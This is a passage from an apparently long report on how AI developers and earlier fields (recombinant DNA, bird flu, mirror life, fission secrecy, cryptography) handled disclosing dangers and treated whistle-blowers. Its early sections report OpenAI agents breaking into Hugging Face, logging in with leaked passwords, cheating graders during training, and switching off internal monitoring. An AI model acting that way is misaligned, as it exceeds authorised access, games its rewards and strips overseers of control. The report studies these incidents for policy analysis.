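OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. If reviewers decide not to make a case public, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leaders. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide rules existed.

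OpenAI wrote in a post that its disclosures before the process began had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company had more choice about making some of the main disclosures than others.

| What OpenAI disclosed in 2026 | Date | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of a model built for long tasks | 20 July | OpenAI |
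| The break-in at Hugging Face | 21 July | Hugging Face, without knowing the culprit |
| Posts on a German wiki | 5 September | Outside researchers |
| Six cases under the new process | 16 September | OpenAI |

Only the July report on long tasks looks fully voluntary. OpenAI volunteered the six cases in September, but it had promised the process under pressure, after the wiki embarrassed the company. In *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), an analyst told ABC News that the process was internal and voluntary but still a step in the right direction, and that it might push other developers to do the same.

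By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the latest four all dated from June, and that OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. Deadlines of six or 12 days are little use while a company doesn't know that anything has happened. Better monitoring would have revealed those three cases sooner than any promise about publication.

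Other researchers could at least use the published cases. Yoshua Bengio argued in a September essay that automated graders had probably rewarded cheating during the agents' training, which would have made more cheating likely. OpenAI reported improvements to its grading in October. Bengio's essay may not have been the cause, since OpenAI had its own reasons to make them, but a developer can get this kind of technical help only by describing what went wrong.

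Sam Altman told Politico's podcast that OpenAI was preparing to disclose more incidents, none as serious as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). He claimed that most companies would not report the milder cases, such as a model that logged in with a password somebody had left on the web. Where a case involved a security flaw, OpenAI gave the affected organisation time to fix it and often left the announcement to them. Computer security researchers do much the same, although they are usually reporting a flaw they found, while OpenAI's own agents had sometimes exploited the flaw.

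### Investigators and the courts

By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that the company's legal risks were growing as a result.

Among regulators, California acted first. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November. He accused the company of misleading the public about safety and of endangering the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. His office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesman said the lawsuit singled out one company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking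 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*; The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The lawsuit is a hostile response, but Bonta objects to OpenAI's silence about the accidents as well as to the accidents themselves. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents to his investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. In some of the undisclosed cases, another organisation may still have needed time to repair a flaw. But if a court decides that OpenAI misled people by leaving these incidents out, a company in the same position would be safer publishing more.

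The rest of the case, however, gives companies a reason to disclose less. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents inside the company had managed to switch off monitoring, and an OpenAI research paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A laboratory that never looks for such behaviour has no findings for a prosecutor to quote, and a lawyer who read those parts of the complaint would probably advise the next company to publish less.

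The fines are probably the smallest of OpenAI's legal problems. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could also count violations in other ways and reach a much larger figure. The state also wants orders that would change how OpenAI works, and any profits the company made from the practices in question. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, so candour about its agents is not the only source of its legal trouble.

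So far the pressure does not seem to have stopped OpenAI from publishing cases. It had published 19 by mid-October, and Bonta counted 27 a month later. If both figures count the same things, OpenAI disclosed eight more after receiving the subpoena. It may have expected investigators to find the cases anyway and thought it would look better to publish them first, but a company that no one is investigating has less reason to expect that.

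### Employees who raise the alarm

Companies learn of most dangers from their own staff, and several researchers who raised concerns have lost their jobs in disputed circumstances. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter supporting her, so in this case her colleagues directed most of their hostility at Google.

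In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking information. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after checking it for anything sensitive, and that the company had earlier given him a warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his security concerns. The following month Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the requirement.

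OpenAI has since written more protective rules. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, treats retaliation as misconduct and gives AI safety concerns their own category. AIWI, which supports AI whistle-blowers, reviewed the policy and welcomed several parts of it. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, update the employee within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

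At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It first said that they had violated company protocols (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). About a week later, after the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details.

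The researchers deny acting outside their jobs. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak, a contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable enough to monitor, and said he had removed sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT department error, and had reported it within minutes.

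*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026) makes the most detailed public case against OpenAI. Koch and two co-authors help whistle-blowers, so they are hardly neutral, but the timing they describe is awkward for the company. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch also reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

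Altman declined to discuss the three researchers, but said that OpenAI still believed in working with outside testers and expected confidentiality. A company can reasonably want both, because an evaluator may need to see security weaknesses or unreleased models, and an employee who shares more than the agreement allows could do real damage. But "sensitive information" might also cover facts that are merely embarrassing, and only OpenAI can show which kind was involved.

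The dispute therefore depends on documents that outsiders can't see, as Aschenbrenner's did. Under the European presumption of retaliation, OpenAI would have to justify the dismissals. It has not done so publicly, and the researchers have not published their full correspondence. It is also unclear whether the European rules would cover people who say they were simply doing their jobs.

Losing a job clearly counts as a hostile response, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. The three researchers said the way the company had talked about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement there. Another OpenAI employee resigned that weekend in an article for *The Atlantic*, calling the company's current path unacceptable. Unlike someone writing a resignation article, who can choose what to say, an employee answering an evaluator's questions often has to judge on the spot what is sensitive.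 After October, more employees may say nothing until a lawyer has reviewed their answers.

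## How the life sciences have responded to disclosed dangers

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals is partly about how much researchers may tell outsiders about unfinished work. Biologists had few rules about this in 1971, when a student's remarks about her laboratory's plans started the events that led to a worldwide pause in research.

### A telephone call to Stanford

In June 1971, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State about an experiment Berg's group was preparing. The group wanted to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to genes from another organism, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. It then planned to put this DNA into E. coli, a bacterium used in laboratories and found in the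 human gut.

Robert Pollack, a young microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. He thought it would be a disaster if one of these viruses turned out to cause cancer in people. Berg consulted other colleagues, postponed that part of the work in the autumn, and asked Pollack to help organise a conference on the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg postponed the work because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe. The historian Yi (2025) traces much of the later fear and excitement to the experiments that Mertz and a fellow student, John Morrow, planned and then abandoned.

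Pollack's call was cooperative, though hardly gentle. The plan changed because someone with a good argument heard about it in time, as happened with Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 in 2019.

Biologists could also be hostile to caution. That August, Andrew Lewis, an unknown young virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave a talk at Cold Spring Harbor about some hybrid viruses. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the laboratory's new director, went up to him without introducing himself, complained that Lewis had not shared samples, and listed ways of forcing him to. Lewis said he wanted anyone who received the viruses to first acknowledge the possible hazards and take precautions. He sent the samples the next month but kept pressing his superiors for a written agreement with recipients, and the NIH eventually took such precautions.

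### The pause of 1974

By 1973 new techniques had made it much easier to combine DNA from different species. At a conference that June, two researchers asked the chairs to make time to discuss the dangers. The participants voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter. The Academy then asked Berg to lead a committee.

In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to join its members in a moratorium on two types of experiment. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might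 have to abandon some worthwhile work. The paper's 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed some of the new techniques, so they were putting off experiments of their own.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls "widespread consternation" among scientists about the restrictions, the reasons for them and how the committee had announced them. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wrote to *Nature* that he wished the statement had been less pompous. His complaint was partly understandable, because the journal had dropped a word from its version, which then seemed to ban his long-standing research. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, stopped experiments he was already doing and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter limits in some respects.

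Even so, Berg says that everyone observed the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine agrees. Nobody can rule out that a laboratory cheated, but the compliance is more impressive because many of those who complied thought the request was mistaken.

### The vote at Asilomar

The committee had also asked for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media.

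The scientists quarrelled for three and a half days. Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now demanded an end to it, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist, feared that the recommendations would become law. A group called Science for the People argued in a letter that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely by themselves and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained the lawsuits that could follow if something escaped. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

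On the last morning Berg asked for a show of hands on the organisers' statement, which set the terms for ending the pause. Four or five people voted against it, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. He and Watson had been among the 11 people who called for the pause.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the research could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but that a few kinds had to wait because no existing laboratory could contain them safely enough. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted a provisional version of the statement as interim rules for government-supported laboratories. The NIH funded the vast majority of this research in the United States, so a scientist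 who ignored the rules could lose a grant. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that companies voluntarily followed the later guidelines too.

The danger turned out to be very small. Berg wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975.

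Berg believes that researchers earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. But Fredrickson, who ran the NIH in the years that followed, describes half a decade of recriminations, with angry town meetings and attempts to have the courts ban the work. The restrictions did not ease substantially until the end of 1978. A researcher who watched this might have concluded that openness had saved the field from worse laws, or that Berg should have kept his worries to himself.

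### Bird flu

Berg's committee acted before most of the experiments had taken place, but in 2011 two groups disclosed results they already had. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had each made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. Before these experiments, scientists did not know whether it could adapt to spread among mammals.

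The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to examine them. On 20 December the government passed on the board's request that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. Scientific American (2012) reported that the authors and journals agreed, on condition that those who needed the details could get them.

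The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different worry, warning in a statement that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012) reproduces that the research could undermine a pandemic flu framework its members had adopted that year. Under the framework, countries share flu virus samples and expect to benefit from what scientists learn. A country where H5N1 is common would have less reason to send samples abroad if it received only part of the results.

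On 20 January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make the virus more transmissible in mammals. *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) had 39 signatories. The pause was voluntary, but Fouchier admitted that he and the other organisers had feared the government would move to stop the research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The heads of the NIH and of the institute that had funded both projects praised the scientists for acting responsibly.

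The NSABB looked at revised versions of the papers in March and changed its advice. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections. Most members now thought that the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future, that the information might improve the monitoring of flu in animals, and that censoring it might damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would be directly useful to an attacker, and that existing monitoring was too poor to make much use of it. The two groups disagreed even though they had read the same manuscripts and heard the same experts.

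The board also noted that there was still no secure way to share sensitive results with selected people. Without one, the journals could hardly meet the condition they had agreed to in December. Limiting access was easier for Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, because a company can let people use a model without giving them a copy, whereas sharing a scientific method means disclosing all of it.

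Both papers came out later that year. The pause lasted much longer than 60 days, and by October 2012 its three initiators, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, wanted to end it. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012), they pointed out that some countries had already made decisions about safety rules. Although they wanted to resume work, they were also the ones who judged whether the moratorium's aims had been met. They declared it over in January 2013, writing in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others".

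### Horsepox

A few years later David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a smallpox relative that scientists believe no longer exists in nature, using DNA ordered from a company. Evans told a WHO committee about the work in November 2016. Journalists reported it in July 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018.

Horsepox is not known to threaten people, but biosecurity experts objected because the work suggested that someone could rebuild smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination wiped it out. They thought a published account would make this easier. Evans answered that everyone ought to have realised it was possible, and that horsepox might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. A company that hoped to sell such a vaccine had helped pay for the research.

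*Science* and *Nature Communications* had rejected the paper. The dual-use research committee at its eventual publisher decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Journals are entitled to disagree, so an author usually needs only one of them to accept a paper. By then, critics could prevent little, because Evans had already shown that the project was feasible. Their objections might have achieved more if he had heard them before he ordered the DNA.

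### The scientists who knew about the babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the resulting children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born from the embryos in China in 2018. Before the news broke, he had confided in several American scientists, some of them at Stanford, about his plans or the pregnancy. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, objected by email and asked to be left out of it. Others told He it was a bad idea or urged him to get proper ethical approval, but none of the scientists warned the public.

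The reaction was very different after *MIT Technology Review* broke the story in November. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so, as did many of the world's leading gene-editing researchers. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and at the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Stanford investigated its staff's dealings with him and cleared them of misconduct.

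The people who knew about He Jiankui's plan had some reason to hesitate. He Jiankui had told them in confidence, some of them seem to have assumed he would not go through with it, and there was no obvious office to contact about an experiment in another country. They objected in private, roughly as Pollack had in 1971. Berg responded to Pollack by postponing his experiment, but He Jiankui went ahead with his. Private advice is only a limited form of cooperation when the person receiving it ignores it and everyone else stays quiet.

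The authorities imprisoned He Jiankui for the experiment, not for talking about it, and the people he confided in had kept his secret. A scientist who remembers only the prison sentence might miss this and decide never to confide in colleagues.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to stop the creation of a mirror-image bacterium before anybody could build one. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms have "right-handed" DNA and "left-handed" proteins. A few researchers had hoped to build a bacterium with all these molecules reversed, partly out of curiosity and partly because it might manufacture long-lasting drugs.

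Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly to kill it. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought no safeguard would be good enough, because someone else could remove it once the first mirror bacterium existed.

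Most of the group had doubted the danger at first, and some had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. They wanted funders to refuse such work and wanted limits on a few of the last steps towards it, such as making a complete mirror genome. They did not want new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be medically useful.

The response so far has been very cooperative. Two of the scientists reported the following year in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, everyone working towards mirror bacteria had stopped. After another meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Further meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National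 Academies began a study. By October, people who run universities' safety offices had joined the discussion. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) comments on a workshop about the practical side of biosafety and biosecurity.

Scientists find it harder to agree on how far research toward a mirror bacterium should go. A rule against making the finished organism would restrict almost nobody today, but a rule against making its components could affect chemists who make mirror molecules for medicine. The two scientists in Think Global Health conceded that it was unclear what the rules should be or how anyone would enforce them.

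The group had several advantages over OpenAI in 2019. It had no product to advertise and was asking people not to build something, so few could suspect it of boasting. The benefits of mirror life looked small, and other methods could provide most of them. The work was also at least a decade from completion. James Smith, who directs a fund that organises these discussions, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, which is more than a student with a free computing grant could afford. He also said that a newcomer could become a country's leading expert on mirror life policy within weeks or months, which suggests that few people have yet examined the arguments closely enough to disagree.

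### Who can stop a project

Biologists work among institutions that can block risky work, while AI has only rough equivalents. The biologists in these cases did not obviously behave better than AI researchers. Watson bullied a junior colleague for samples, and several eminent people kept quiet about gene-edited babies.

| Control | In biology | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | The NIH can withhold grants | Investors, and firms that lend computers |
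| Review before work begins | Biosafety committees at universities | Reviews inside some companies |
| Journals | *Science* and *Nature* delayed the H5N1 papers | Conferences, but authors can post papers online |
| Scarce facilities | Few laboratories can handle the worst germs | Few companies can train the largest models |

Funders probably make the biggest difference. In October 2014, after further worries about laboratory safety, the US government paused new funding for certain experiments that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017. Government funders would have much less leverage over AI, because companies build nearly all of the most powerful models and cancelling every research grant would hardly affect them. The companies' investors could stop the work, but they invested because they want it to succeed.

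Committees in biology can also act early, whereas ethics reviewers at AI conferences see work only when it is finished. Specialist bodies sort microbes by how dangerous they are, and a university's biosafety committee can look up the organism in a proposal before the work begins. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted something like this for AI but thought it would be difficult, because much AI research develops very general abilities whose uses nobody can list in advance. For example, a committee that reviewed the plan for GPT-2 in 2018 would have learned only that OpenAI wanted to predict the next word in a sentence.

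Biologists also have a selfish reason to be careful, because a dangerous microbe that escapes is likely to infect the people in the laboratory first. In 2019, few AI researchers thought that their own language model might harm them first.

All of these controls have gaps. *H5N1 Merry-Go-Round* (Mellon, 2012), a presentation by a University of Wisconsin administrator, shows that the university's biosafety committee and a separate biosecurity task force had reviewed Kawaoka's project, including its possible misuse, before the government funded it. The dispute still began only when the papers were ready to publish. The NSABB complained that no specific guidelines existed for such experiments and that institutions ought to identify these problems at the start. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised his own money and forged his ethical approval, so the usual controls barely constrained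 him. Private money also helped fund Evans's work, and companies fund much other biology.

### How unusual Asilomar was

Asilomar, which people often cite when they want AI researchers to show restraint, is a rare case in biology. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the pause that led up to it was the first time researchers of any kind had agreed, without being forced, to suspend work in a new area. When flu researchers paused their work in 2012, Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and could find only one earlier American example, the one Berg began. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, a law professor's blog post, counts at least two Asilomars and several doubtful cases.

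The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* searched more widely and found only six cases that somewhat resembled AI. Self-governance seemed more likely when the risk was easy to see, the field was small, the government looked ready to step in, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported it. Recombinant DNA met all of these conditions. AI now meets some of them, including having many respected scientists who are worried, but the field is too large for much of its leadership to meet in one room, as molecular biology's did in the chapel at Asilomar.

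Whether a call to halt research succeeds depends more on who makes it than on how many people support it. Eleven scientists were enough to halt recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, because they ran the laboratories that wanted to do them and the NIH funded most of the other laboratories. Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, but most of them had no power to stop a training run.

The 1974 request was also fairly small. The pause covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months, and the scientists expected to go back to work. Grace doubts that they would have closed down a large area of research on suspicion alone, since many of them believed that nobody should constrain science and wanted to keep the government out. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that researchers will accept a short delay than that they would give up a technology. The mirror life scientists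 are asking for something closer to giving up a technology, but before anyone has much to lose.

Berg doubted that the Asilomar method would work for newer disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells. In 2004 he argued that his own generation had succeeded because it raised the problem itself and dealt with it before two hostile camps could form. The newer disputes involved clashes of deeply held values and, increasingly, economic interests. Economic interests soon entered recombinant DNA research too, when Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year after Asilomar.

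## How physicists, cryptographers and security researchers have responded

In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish the results of their uranium experiments, because he feared that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. They could go on experimenting, whereas Berg's committee later asked biologists to stop certain experiments.

### Szilard's request

Szilard had worried about this longer than anyone else. Since 1933 he had been thinking about a chain reaction, in which the breakdown of one atom sets off the next. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on letters, telegrams and interviews, writes that leading British physicists received the idea coolly. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't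 work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time. He had also patented it to control its use, and they suspected that he wanted to make money. OpenAI's critics later made much the same two complaints about GPT-2.

The danger became far more plausible in January 1939, when news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that it was prudent to play down the possibility. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he thought it prudent to assume one would happen and take precautions.

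On 2 February Szilard wrote an oddly tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He said he might send a cable in a few weeks and was writing only so that the cable would make sense. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own work on uranium but not secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

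The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. As they finished writing up their results, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, again pressed Fermi not to publish. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers.

At the end of March, Szilard's circle finally sent Paris a definite plan. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted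 that anyone could build an atomic bomb or keep the important results secret.

Joliot-Curie's group refused. He believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also wanted money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to raise if others published first. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. An American news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had made their discovery before them. Szilard cabled that the Washington work concerned something harmless, and Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish now.

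In April the French group estimated in *Nature* that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took the chain reaction seriously, and some in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published as well.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an early account of the American bomb project, lists Fermi among the physicists behind the attempt to withhold fission research from publication and names Joliot-Curie as the one who refused. This makes the Americans sound more united than they were. Fermi had disliked the idea from the start, and Columbia had not yet decided whether to go ahead with it when the French refused. Many colleagues bluntly disagreed with Szilard, but nobody seems to have punished him for raising the alarm.

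### Why the censorship of 1940 held

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on uranium, but American journals carried on. Szilard withheld a paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and gave up on it, a mistake that Fermi's figure might have shown them. They relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen and never got enough of it.

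In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley reported that they had made a new element, neptunium. They had not realised this was the first step towards plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Scientists from as far away as Britain protested against the publication, two years before Merton described scientists' indignation at secrecy.

The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had recently joined a committee of the National Research Council. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A group of physicists cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a few people. Breit expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the censorship covered all American research on fission. The government took no part. In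 April an admiral had told Szilard that the scientists could censor themselves however they thought necessary.

Fear of Germany probably did the most to make this possible. France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley said he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Breit's plan was also easier to carry out than Szilard's. Both plans protected credit by recording dates, so credit doesn't explain the difference. Szilard needed the consent of competing laboratories in four countries, any of which could ruin the plan. Breit had an official position and needed only the American editors to agree, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal. European scientists had already stopped publishing for their own reasons, so an American who waited was less likely to be beaten to publication.

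Szilard also noticed that young physicists who had not yet built a reputation gave up more by not publishing, so he suggested adding to their salaries to compensate them. The government's uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy, and there is no sign that anyone took up his suggestion.

### Cryptography and the arms-export law

American cryptographers came under pressure in peacetime, more from officials than from colleagues. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the ideas that underlie modern cryptography, a subject the NSA had largely monopolized until then. Hellman later recalled that civilian researchers were "ecstatic" and the NSA "apoplectic", according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

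In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was planning a symposium that October. He warned that the institute and its speakers might face prosecution under an arms export law. He gave only a home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had written on his own initiative.

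Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought that publishing was legal but added that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at first wanted to give their talks anyway. After talking to their families, they let Hellman present for them, partly because a long court case would be harder on a student than on a professor. They stood on stage while he spoke, and nobody prosecuted them. Meyer's letter was still a hostile response, because a reasonable student might well have withdrawn the work.

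George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received a more official threat. Six months after the university applied for a patent on his encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not tell him how long the order would last or how to appeal. After a public outcry, the office withdrew the order in June 1978.

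In 1980 Inman objected to two applications for National Science Foundation grants, arguing that publishing the likely results would harm national security. He suggested that the applicants talk to the NSA about funding. Leonard Adleman, one of the applicants, feared that the NSA would classify his work. The foundation eventually funded both projects, but it made Adleman promise to report anything that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it.

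That year a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer tried to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA, but could also ignore the advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

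By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the scheme and raised concerns about two, and everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. These figures exclude papers that researchers chose not to submit. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually well suited to such a scheme because its few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year and there was an agency that understood their work. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme lasted a decade and then fell apart as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

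Both men later had second thoughts. Hellman regretted letting his ego decide the matter, although he still thought he had been right about the need for strong civilian encryption. Inman had feared that foreign governments would quickly adopt the new methods and the NSA would no longer be able to read their messages, but those governments adopted the methods much more slowly than he expected. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, he said he would now want to know how soon researchers could make encryption available to companies. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, they consulted the government before telling the public anything.

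### From legal threats to bug bounties

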